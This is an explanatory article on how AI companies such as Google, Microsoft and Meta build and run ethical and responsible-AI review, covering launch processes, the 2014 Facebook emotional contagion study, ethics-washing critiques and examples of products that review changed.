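# Ethical review inside AI companies: how the major labs have built, used, postponed and cut it

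## What ethical review in an AI company is, and how to tell whether it is an afterthought

Ethical review in an AI company is any set procedure for examining the possible harm of a system, product or research paper before the company goes ahead with it. The procedure can range from a questionnaire to review by a committee with the power to refuse approval. Large technology companies began building such procedures around 2014. Much of the work falls under "responsible AI", the usual company label for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and harm to users. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Twitter and Meta (called Facebook until 2021) all took it up, as did two younger companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

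At first no law required most of this review, and people disagree about how substantial it is. Critics say that companies subordinate it to product launches. Companies tend to answer that it has moved into ordinary product development, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. Others think competition determines how much review gets done, whatever a company intends. Who is right depends a good deal on who does the reviewing, when they do it and what they can stop.

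### The forms review takes

A company can run several of these at once, and the large ones usually do.

| Form | Who runs it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | Executives adopt them, with help from legal and policy staff | Nothing directly; they give employees a text to appeal to |
| Central ethics team | A manager in research, engineering, legal or policy | Usually advice; it can require changes only if leadership grants that power |
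| Specialists in product teams | The product's own managers | Everyday design choices, within the product's schedule |
| Review committee | Senior staff from several departments | Approval, conditions or refusal, for the cases that reach it |
| Review of research papers | Research managers, often with legal or communications staff | Whether employees may publish a paper, and with what changes |
| Outside board | People from outside the company, on terms the company usually writes | Mostly recommendations; sometimes binding rulings on a narrow class of cases |
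| Pre-release testing | Internal testers, sometimes with outside experts | What the findings are; someone else usually decides whether they delay the release |
| Safety framework (a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, or for a halt) | A safety team does the measuring; executives or the board usually decide | Which safeguards a model needs, and whether work on it pauses |

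Much of the right-hand column is advice. Paper review carries a veto over what the company's researchers publish, but not over its products. The committee comes closest to what an outsider probably imagines by "ethical review", and its power depends on which cases reach it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. A few described a mandatory impact assessment at the start of development, after which a committee had to approve any product marked as a "sensitive use". Most of the others suggested they had no formal process.

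That may be changing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work. The earlier studies mostly describe individuals improvising, while those from 2023 onward describe dedicated jobs, steering committees and internal audits. But most of the studies rely on interviews, and hardly any of the researchers watched the work as it happened.

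### How a product reaches launch

*Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application, and reports that Google sometimes performs up to 70 a week. That is too many to discuss each one at length, so a large company needs a routine for launches, and any ethical review has to be part of that routine.

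The routine starts with the product team, the managers and engineers who own a product and decide what to build and when to ship it. Engineers build it, and if it relies on AI they train a model or adapt an existing one. Reviewers then assess the launch, and their reviews may cover privacy, security, law, reliability and publicity. Coda's *Rethinking Google's Famous LaunchCal*, a 2021 template by a former Google and YouTube product manager, imitates the internal calendar Google used for this, in which a launch had to collect "approval bits". Under Google's *Getting Approval*, a set of instructions for staff who want to release open-source code, employees may not change the approvers or downgrade a bit to "FYI" unless specifically told to.

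The template's author concedes that launchers can see reviewers as a "tax", and that the worst feeling is last-minute feedback that sends a team back to the beginning. Google's reliability engineers admit that colleagues sidestep any process they find too burdensome, especially when a deadline is close, so they kept their checklist short. At one point a new question needed a vice president's approval, and the engineers still want each question to have a justification, ideally a previous launch disaster. In their chapter, "safe" means that the servers stay up. The checklist does include a question about whether a user could abuse the service, and the suggested remedy is to limit the number of requests. Justifying questions by past disasters works for outages, which are quick and obvious, but it would work rather badly for ethical review, because a biased model can do harm for years without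 setting off an alarm inside the company.

Product managers hold the decision mostly because they control the time and the people. Running a fairness evaluation or relabeling a flawed dataset takes staff, and Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers who had no budget of their own had to ask product teams to pay for such work out of project funds. Leadership set the launch dates, and product managers resisted recommendations that threatened those dates. Incentives also favor launching quickly. Meta judges its product teams partly on how fast they launch, according to Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*.

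Product managers describe their own power more modestly. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them and surveyed 303 people in product roles, with funding from Google. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set higher up, and they looked to senior management for the hard ethical decisions. But engineers tend to think the product manager decides. Both can be right, because the product manager decides whether an engineer spends two weeks on a problem, while an executive decides whether the launch date moves. An ethics specialist without the support of either can do little except try to persuade them.

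A company can also change its process so that human review is no longer the default. Meta used to hold back updates until human risk assessors had approved them. Under the process that Allyn and Bond described in May 2025, the product team fills in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. According to internal documents, Meta would automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the privacy trade association IAPP, a Meta representative disputed the emphasis and insisted that humans still control the process and that the software applies decisions people have written down in advance. That may well be true, but human review used to happen unless someone waived it, and under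 the new process it happens if the project carries new risks or the team asks for it.

### Why the law did not require it

Universities have had compulsory ethical review for decades. US regulations, chiefly a set of rules known as the Common Rule, require committees called institutional review boards to review federally funded research on human subjects, as Stanford University Press' *Introduction for Regulating Human Research* explains. The boards ask whether the risks are reasonable and whether people have a proper chance to consent. Many universities extend the Common Rule to all their research on people, but it does not cover research that a private company pays for itself. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) identified this gap as the real source of that year's controversy over Facebook's research.

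The controversy concerned an experiment on Facebook's News Feed, the ranked stream of friends' posts. For one week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors, both then at Cornell, altered the feeds of 689,003 people. In one group, each post containing a positive word had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of being left out each time a person viewed the feed. Another group had posts with negative words left out in the same way, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words, a drop of about a tenth of a percentage point, and slightly more negative ones. The researchers called this emotional contagion.

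The Facebook study of emotional contagion found a tiny effect, but it caused outrage when the journal *PNAS* published it in June 2014. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a section of a textbook on social research, reduces the outrage to two complaints: nobody had consented to anything beyond Facebook's standard terms of service, and no third party had given the study a meaningful ethical review.

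Neither Cornell's review board nor *PNAS* held the experiment to the standard it would have applied to an ordinary academic study. The board decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own internal purposes. *PNAS* normally expects authors to follow the Common Rule, but its editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow it when collecting the data. Verma stood by the decision to publish but was still concerned that the company's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

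Facebook responded by building its own review process. In October 2014 its chief technology officer conceded in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014) that a wider and more senior group should have looked at the study, and announced a panel of senior researchers with engineering, legal, privacy and policy staff. Work on particular groups of people, or on deeply personal matters such as emotions, would need enhanced review before it began. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the process two years later. Every proposal went to a research lead with training in ethics, who could approve a test of a button's colour but had to send sensitive work to a group of five experts. Sensitive work began only when the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and that the team had dealt with the risks.

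On paper, that rule is stricter than a majority vote, but outsiders had little means of checking it. All five members were Facebook employees, and the company declined to name them, according to a news digest from the Benton Institute. When Facebook first announced the panel, the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health-law centre at Harvard, warned that nobody could judge it without knowing much more about its members and methods. The center also noted that ethics boards err in both directions and sometimes block research that ought to go ahead. The panel reviewed only research, and decisions about shipping features stayed with the launch process, which had a separate privacy review.

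That privacy review was an early exception, since companies usually reviewed themselves by choice. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, made privacy reviews of products compulsory.

### Responsible AI and AI safety

This work draws on two fairly separate traditions, responsible AI and AI safety. Responsible AI builds on research into bias, privacy, design and law, and mostly concerns harm to people from systems already in use or about to be, such as a hiring tool that marks women down or a face-recognition system that fails on darker skin. AI safety grew out of worry about what more capable systems might do, such as help someone make a weapon or act against their operators' instructions. A safety team therefore tends to examine a model, sometimes before anyone has decided which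 products will use it, while an ethics team more often examines a product. The boundary is blurry, though. When Deng and colleagues searched for studies of responsible AI, their keywords included "safety" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) as well as "fairness" and "ethics".

An account of ethical review needs to cover both the ethics and safety traditions. If a company closed its ethics team and doubled its safety team, counting only one team's staff would suggest either a retreat or a commitment, depending on the team. Neither kind of work can replace the other, since testing whether a model helps with weapons doesn't show whether a lending model treats applicants fairly. But the two are in the same position within the company, because both need time before a release and someone with the power to act on bad news.

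### Three tests

Three questions help establish whether ethical review is an afterthought: whether it comes early enough to matter (timing), whether it can stop or change something (authority), and whether it survives cuts and competition (durability). These are harder for a company to evade than the general charge, which it can rebut by pointing to a web page of principles.

The ethics workers who spoke to Ali and colleagues had their best experiences when product teams consulted them at the idea stage. Often, though, teams consulted them between training and deployment, when they had to scramble to fix problems, if a fix was feasible at all. It is a bad sign if reviewers first see a system after the launch date is fixed. An approval dated before building began is a good sign. Google Cloud requires something similar for major technical changes, which can proceed only after each expert, including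 those for security and reliability, approves the design. So early, compulsory review is possible at a very large technology company, at least for failures that cost the company money.

Ethical review probably has real authority if reviewers have delayed, changed or stopped something that the product team wanted to ship as it was. A recorded objection followed by an unchanged launch suggests the opposite, especially if no senior person had to answer the objection. The number of refusals alone is a misleading measure. A powerless review refuses very little, but so may one that starts early, because teams have already dropped or fixed their worst ideas. The changes that reviewers secured need to be counted too, and companies seldom publish either figure.

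Durability takes years to observe. A good sign is that a named team still carries out the same review with the same powers after layoffs or a rival's surprise release. Bad signs are that the company dissolves the team and nobody takes over its decisions, or that the review shrinks whenever a competitor releases a product. A reorganisation, meaning a change in which team does the work or whom it reports to, is not proof either way, but it can do harm. One intern described having three bosses in three months to Ali and colleagues, and people who work by persuasion lose a lot when the colleagues they have persuaded move on.

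The answers can differ for a single review body, as they do for Facebook's research panel. It passes on timing, since sensitive research could not start without it. It passes on authority as far as the written rule goes, but in its 2014 and 2016 announcements Facebook did not describe any study that the panel turned down. Two years, with the scandal still fresh, is too short a time to judge the new procedure's durability.

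## The view that company ethics work is subordinate by design

Facebook set up its research panel after a scandal and staffed it with its own employees. Critics of the industry see a general pattern in cases like this, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A technology company's core task is to ship products.
2. Journalists, legislators and some of its own employees demand that it also behave ethically.
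3. The company responds with visible structures, such as principles and an ethics team, and keeps them apart from the core task.
4. The structures therefore protect its reputation and delay regulation more than they change its products.

Few people dispute the first two steps. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics at large technology companies. Nearly all cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. One interviewee said employees get rewarded for revenue, launches, and the time people spend on a site or app.

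The dispute is about the other two steps. Critics call the result "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, but they use the term for two different accusations. One is that a company uses ethics to look responsible without changing what it builds. A blog post, Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), makes a strong version of this accusation, claiming that companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp the latest project while refusing any change that would slow development or hurt profits. The other is that companies keep an ethical debate going to postpone or prevent laws, which is what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger meant by the term, according to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. A company could be guilty of only one of these. For example, an ethics team that improves products might still help a lobbyist argue that no law is needed.

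### How policy comes apart from practice

Sociologists call the separation in the third step decoupling. In 1977, Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. To keep the work going, organizations connect it only loosely to the structures. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

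Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, drew attention to another kind of decoupling, in which people follow a policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its goal.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its published policy requires a fairness test before every release to check that the share of women the software shortlists is within five percentage points of the share of men. In one version, the company makes 40 releases in a year and tests six of them. It ships the others close to a deadline with the test marked "to follow". Anyone with access to the release records could quickly find this gap between policy and practice.

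In another version, the company tests all 40 releases and all pass. But the test uses a tidy set of old résumés, from which the software shortlists 30 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women. Many real applicants took a few years off to raise children, most of them women, and the software ranks them low. In use, it shortlists 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women. Everyone has followed the policy and the records look perfect, so only someone who measured what happened to the applicants would notice a gap between means and ends.

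According to Ali and colleagues, Bromley and Powell think this gap between means and ends has become more common. Demands for transparency make it embarrassing for an organization to ignore its own policy, so it complies, but the compliance may achieve very little where outcomes are hard to measure. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a prime candidate for this gap. If they are right, a company can't answer the critics just by showing that it carried out every review it promised.

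"By design" suggests a plan, but company ethics work can become subordinate without one. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When a firm's response developed locally, without central coordination, it could be intentional or unplanned.

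Gaps between ethical principles and practice also appear where commercial motives are weaker. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, some of them in law enforcement and civil society groups. They broadly shared an ethical purpose, yet some of their concerns never reached the finished system, partly because they were unsure what the data meant. Features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator worried about missed victims and a support worker worried about surveillance can sincerely disagree about what a responsible system would do. A gap between principle and practice is therefore weak evidence on its own that profit caused it.

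### How ethics work can stay subordinate without bad faith

Metcalf and colleagues see no reason to doubt that people inside these companies want to do good, ethical work. But they argue that three beliefs common in the industry, which they call "logics", limit what ethics staff can propose.

Technological solutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems, encourages a search for the right ethics checklist or toolkit. One management consultant told the researchers that an AI system will have no issue if the data is good and somebody has checked it for fairness. But many of the most stubborn social harms come from products that work exactly as intended, as Moss later pointed out at a seminar reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020). Microsoft, for example, presented its face recognition system's improved performance on darker skin as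 inclusion. The technologist Nabil Hassein, quoted in Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), had already asked whose interests a system that reliably identifies Black people would serve, a question that a fairness test can't answer.

Metcalf and colleagues use "meritocracy" to mean the belief that success reflects ability, and that this ability carries over to other matters, including ethics. This belief leads companies to trust engineers to judge which harms are realistic, and leads some in the industry to dismiss legislators who get technical details wrong. It also makes a failure look like one employee's mistake rather than the company's.

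The third logic is market fundamentalism, the belief that an unencumbered market will reward the best solutions. For ethics staff, this mostly means that their proposals must not cost much. A senior research leader told the researchers that people who see a process as a roadblock without value "literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

The researchers fear that procedures built on these beliefs will make small failures routine. They compare this to NASA before the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, when engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly and came to treat warning signs as normal. They also expect companies to copy one another's responses to public scandals, and so to share blind spots. An engineer told them that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

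This is probably the most plausible version of the critics' view, since it explains how ethics work could stay subordinate even in a company full of well-meaning people. But the evidence for it is limited. Interviews and fieldwork can show how staff think about ethics, but not how often ethics work changed a product, and Metcalf and colleagues concede that success and failure are hard to tell apart in this work.

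### Reputation and delay

If principles exist mainly to protect a company's reputation, they would probably avoid restricting its business. The media scholar Luke Munn points to more than 80 lists of AI principles, most of them vague and many with no means of enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*. Greene and colleagues closely read seven prominent statements, including those of OpenAI, the police-equipment maker Axon and the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies. None of the statements applied as much ethical scrutiny to business decisions as to design decisions, and none offered "not building" as an alternative. Axon's chief executive made clear that the company's ethics board had no veto.

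The Toronto Declaration came closest to an exception, advising companies to "consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination was too high. Its drafters came largely from human rights organizations, yet even they went no further than "consider", so corporate self-interest can't fully explain why such documents are so mild.

Companies also pay for university research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare this with the tobacco industry, which funded science partly to appear socially responsible. They looked into the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company.

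Abdalla and Abdalla's counts for all professors working on AI give the same share, 48 out of 83, or 58 percent. Companies therefore seem to have funded ethics researchers at about the same rate as AI researchers generally. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim to prove intent, since it took lawsuits to expose the tobacco companies' intentions. They argue that funding distorts research whatever the funder intends. That may well be true, but a count of who received money doesn't measure how it affected their work.

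The claim about delaying regulation goes back at least to Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), which argued that "ethics" had become the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for governments unable or unwilling to legislate. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. When asked about the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, the speaker in effect blamed the British government.

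Metzinger belonged to a group of 52 experts who wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission, published in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta count 26 members from companies and their lobbying associations, and four experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as scoring citizens. Industry members pushed to remove the term, and the final text uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. In an op-ed that Haggstrom (2019) quotes, Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time".

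There is some direct evidence of delay in this case. The same group also had to advise on legislation, and it broke off that discussion in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines. A tight deadline explains this as well as a corporate plan does. Metzinger also considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. The EU adopted a binding AI law in 2024, so if the aim was to prevent regulation altogether, it failed there. In any case, influencing public guidelines is quite different from responding to a reviewer's objection to a product.

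### Whether anything could count against the view

Critics can cite a company that ignores its ethics staff as proof that ethics work is subordinate, and dismiss a company that listens to them as seeking publicity. A theory that fits both outcomes equally well predicts neither, and claims about motive are especially prone to this problem. Biopolitical Philosophy calls it "ridiculous" to assume that such companies have a legitimate interest in ethics, which largely settles the question before considering any evidence. The same post's claim about companies refusing changes is much easier to test, because a single expensive delay won by an ethics team would count against it.

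Wagner tried to make the charge testable by distinguishing "thick" from "thin" ethics. To count as thick, an approach needs at least:

- early and regular engagement with everyone affected
- independent outside oversight
- transparent reasons for decisions
- a stable, justified list of standards
- a guarantee that ethics won't replace fundamental rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the company's commitments conflict with the law

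Facebook's panel of employees would fail at least the criterion on outside oversight. But these criteria concern how a company makes decisions, so a company could satisfy all of them and still ship every product unchanged, much like the company that passed all 40 of its fairness tests.

Unadvertised changes that disadvantaged the company would be better evidence, because they can't have been publicity. They are also the hardest to find. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Critics therefore probably undercount what reviewers achieve, but outsiders also can't check a company's hints about private successes.

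Ali and colleagues found that insiders win some changes, though inconsistently. They reject both the "overly simplistic interpretation of ethics washing" and the companies' own story of structural reform. Ethics workers got results by finding allies or by presenting fairness problems as product quality problems. One worker very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, which would be surprising if the work were just for publicity. But the researchers also contacted product managers they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the result is what one would expect if companies keep ethics apart from the core task.

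Ethics work therefore does change some things, but critics can still argue that ethics staff get their way only when it also suits the company. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said much the same, that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". If the critics are right, reviewers should succeed where a harm would bring a lawsuit, a scandal or a worse product, and fail where it falls on people who are not customers and can't easily sue. Evidence that reviewers regularly won expensive changes for those people would refute the claim.

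A hollow ethics board is no reason to dismiss ethics itself. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against treating moral philosophy as nothing more than a cover-up, as a rival to political action, or as ivory-tower talk. Bietti sees ethics as a way of inquiring into what to do, which doesn't commit anyone to a board or to self-regulation. Critics need ethics too, since they can hardly call a review inadequate without some idea of what it should protect. Green (2021) similarly argues that the real disagreement is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it.

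### What the view predicts

If the critics are right, companies will announce new ethics bodies soon after a scandal or when legislators threaten to act, and reviewers will usually see a product after its launch date is fixed.

The view predicts that most reviewers have only advisory authority. Any veto they have should cover matters that bring in little revenue, and the changes they secure should mostly cost the company little. If a reviewer stopped a profitable product without the threat of a scandal, that would be strong evidence against the view.

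If company ethics work is subordinate by design, ethics teams should grow while the public is paying attention and shrink once it stops. Bromley and Powell's theory suggests repeated waves of reform rather than one lasting change. Layoffs support this prediction mainly when they hit ethics staff harder than other employees. If a company cuts a tenth of its workforce and its ethics team shrinks by the same proportion, that is not evidence of subordination.

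## The view that review has become part of ordinary product development

Companies with a small or shrinking ethics team argue that the work has moved into the teams that build the products, where it does more good. A central team often hears about a product late and has to persuade people it barely knows to make changes. A specialist who sits with the engineers hears about the product while it is still an idea. With company-wide rules, nobody has to win the same argument again before every launch. In its *Progress Report* (2026), Google describes its approach to responsible AI as "now fully embedded" in product development and research.

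The best argument for this view is probably the number of launches. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). That is about 48 a week, so a committee that spent an hour on each would need more than a full working week.

This view also has a precedent in the way Microsoft already handled privacy, security and accessibility, which it used as the model for responsible AI (Microsoft, 2021). A central "hub" writes the policy, and "spokes" in the engineering and sales teams apply it. Few people would call security an afterthought just because ordinary engineers do most of the work. But most of responsible AI had no legal pressure comparable to that behind privacy. Microsoft credits its experience with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, with teaching it to build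 such work into its engineering tools, and that law carries fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Product teams seem to prefer rules to advice. When Microsoft tested its first set of responsible AI rules with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams, the participants liked the examples of how problems arise but struggled with open-ended questions. They asked for concrete requirements and for tools that fitted the way they already worked.

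### How Microsoft reviews a system

Microsoft built its review procedure in stages. According to Microsoft, it launched the Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts, in 2017 and adopted six AI principles that Aether had helped write in 2018. It then created the Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy and runs the reviews. In the fall of 2019, it introduced the Responsible AI Standard internally to turn the principles into requirements. It later published the second version (Microsoft 2022).

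Under the 2022 Standard, every AI system needs an impact assessment, which the team completes early, typically while defining the product's purpose. On Microsoft's template, the team explains how the system would solve its intended problem and lists everyone the system affects, with the potential benefits and harms for each. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must revisit it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

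The team then sets its own pass marks, called Responsible Release Criteria, and tests the system against them. Failing a test does not automatically stop the release. Suppose a team building dictation software decides that error rates for any two groups of speakers should differ by at most three percentage points, and testing finds a gap of seven. The team must re-examine its data and design and try to narrow the gap. If the gap is still four or five points, the team documents any factors that might justify it, such as background noise, and tells customers about it. For some other goals, including human oversight, a team that falls short consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the shortfall until it can fix it.

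These rules have some value because they make a bad result awkward to ignore, but they don't clearly give reviewers a veto at this point. Reviewers may have more leverage when the impact assessment comes back to them before the next release stage.

Microsoft handles riskier cases separately. Some uses are "restricted", which means that the Office of Responsible AI has set specific limits on them, as Microsoft explains in a filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Others are "sensitive", because they could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organizations, sets out how a sensitive case proceeds:

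1. An employee, who may be an engineer or a salesperson, reports the case through a central tool.
2. A Responsible AI Champ, a colleague in the same part of the company with extra training, gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looks for guidance from similar past cases.
3. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group.
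4. The hardest cases go up to Aether itself, and senior leadership decides the ones that are both novel and high-impact.
5. The Champ and the Office advise the project team on safeguards, a narrower scope, or dropping the project.

In Microsoft's own example, a law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. The working group refused to support the traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough and a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest, with women and minorities at greater risk of misidentification. It allowed a proof of concept inside the prisons, on condition that people kept control of the system, the customer trained its staff, and the customer came back to Microsoft before going further. Someone had to look at the details to separate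 the three requests this way, because a published principle would not have been enough.

Microsoft spent the past year rebuilding the Standard, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. It now has core requirements for all models, platforms and applications, and extra ones for scenarios such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software assigns the requirements that apply, with quality checks on the process. This resembles the questionnaire Meta introduced in 2025 and has the same weakness, since much depends on the product team describing its own product accurately.

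Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains that division leads rank above the Champs, and corporate vice presidents rank above the division leads. The vice presidents answer for their own group's compliance and sit on a council that meets quarterly under Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer. This arrangement gives responsibility to people who can change a product, but it may also mean that an executive under pressure to ship judges whether the group has done enough to ship.

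### How Google reviews a launch

Google adopted its AI principles in June 2018 and described a review structure for them that December. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, social scientists and human rights specialists, made the first assessment of a project or deal. Senior experts from across the company contributed technical knowledge, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. By that December, Google had carried out more than 100 reviews, approving most of the projects, modifying some and holding back a few.

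By 2026 the work had moved much closer to the launch process. Google writes policies on what its products must not produce, tests models and products against them, and adds safeguards such as filters. Launch reviewers then consider whether those safeguards are enough. A launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models for release. Applications built on a model go through Google's ordinary launch system, where experts in a central group review the risks, and some also go to a forum for their type of product. Monitoring continues after the launch.

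Google staff tested whether Gemini 3, released in November 2025, had reached any "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The risks included cyberattacks, weapons and large-scale manipulation. Google also gave early access to outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to deploy.

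A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence. It does not approve launches.

Reviewers under the 2018 structure considered whether a project was consistent with the principles, and sometimes whether Google should do it at all. In the 2026 procedure, as Google describes it, they mostly consider whether the safeguards are good enough. Google also rewrote the principles in February 2025 and dropped a pledge on weapons. A reviewer who works inside the launch system will probably be better at fixing a product than at questioning whether Google should build it.

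Google also uses "responsibility" more broadly than its critics do. Its 2026 report devotes several pages to flood forecasts, eye screening and scientific discovery, on the grounds that responsible AI includes helping people as well as avoiding harm. These benefits are real, but they don't show that anyone properly reviewed Google's other products. Google did test the eye-screening model on existing records, then in India and Thailand, and obtained the European marking for medical devices. But reviewers had unusually strong support on that project, because medical products need regulators' approval.

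### Staff and case numbers

Microsoft has published more figures than Google has.

| What the company counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff working on responsible AI | 2023 | Rose from 350 to 400 |
| Microsoft sensitive-use reviews | July 2019 to January 2021 | More than 200 |
| Microsoft sensitive-use submissions | 2019 to June 2026 | More than 1,900 |
| Of these, in the latest year | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
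| Generative AI products and features that Microsoft reviewed before release | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 |
| Operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team | 2025 | More than 100 |
| Exercises by Google's content red team | 2025 | More than 350 |

The staffing figure dates from 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) adds that more than half of these people did the work full-time, and that the increase included existing employees as well as new hires. Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team the same year, so a company can report a growing headcount even when it has lost its best-known ethics team.

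Employees do seem to use the sensitive-use procedure. Almost a quarter of all submissions since 2019 came in the latest year, nearly twice the annual average for the earlier years. More than 30 percent of the cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30 percent were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. In 2024, 77 percent of cases had involved generative AI, so the kinds of cases reviewed have changed with the technology.

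More reviews could mean more scrutiny or just more products. The depth of review also varies a lot. The Red Team ran roughly one operation for every 25 generative AI releases, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same period and one operation may cover several products. Product teams must therefore do most of the testing themselves, as the companies recommend, and this worries critics of their view.

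Neither company publishes, alongside its account of launch review, how many launches the reviewers delayed or refused.

### Products that review changed or stopped

The companies can still point to particular decisions. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its face service, which other businesses build into their own software, would stop inferring people's emotional states, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. Microsoft (2022) said the change was part of bringing the service into line with the Standard, which requires a team to show that a system is a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, that the link between expressions and feelings may not hold across regions and groups of people, and that inferring emotions raised privacy concerns. According to a separate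 Microsoft announcement, new customers lost access at once and existing ones had a year to stop using the features. The company kept them for controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

Review clearly had some authority here, but it came late. Activists and academics had been warning for years that face analysis software could be biased, unreliable or invasive, according to *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* (Hill, 2022). The cost to Microsoft is harder to judge because it did not announce what the features earned. It kept selling the part of the service that checks whether two faces match, though customers now had to apply for it. Companies such as Uber used that part to confirm that drivers matched their accounts (Fortune, 2022). Microsoft's loss was probably modest, since it gave up the features with the weakest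 science behind them and kept the one with an obvious commercial use.

Another Microsoft product, Custom Neural Voice, creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. After a sensitive-uses review, Microsoft restricted who could buy it, defined the acceptable uses, and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker had taken part in creating the voice. Customers included AT&T and the insurer Progressive. Turning some buyers away must have cost Microsoft money, though again it has not published an amount.

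Most of what reviewers achieve is probably smaller than this. Testers of MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft image generator, noticed that it might add children to a scene when the user had asked only for people jumping on a trampoline, for example. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through a sensitive-uses review before its release in 2026. It must ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance.

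The last of these restrictions concerns employees, although their employers are the ones who buy the product. Reviewers may therefore have protected people who are not customers, which critics predict they will fail to do. But AI that evaluates workers is classed as high-risk under EU law, so Microsoft had its own reason to avoid it. Microsoft also doesn't say which changes reviewers demanded and which the product team would have made anyway.

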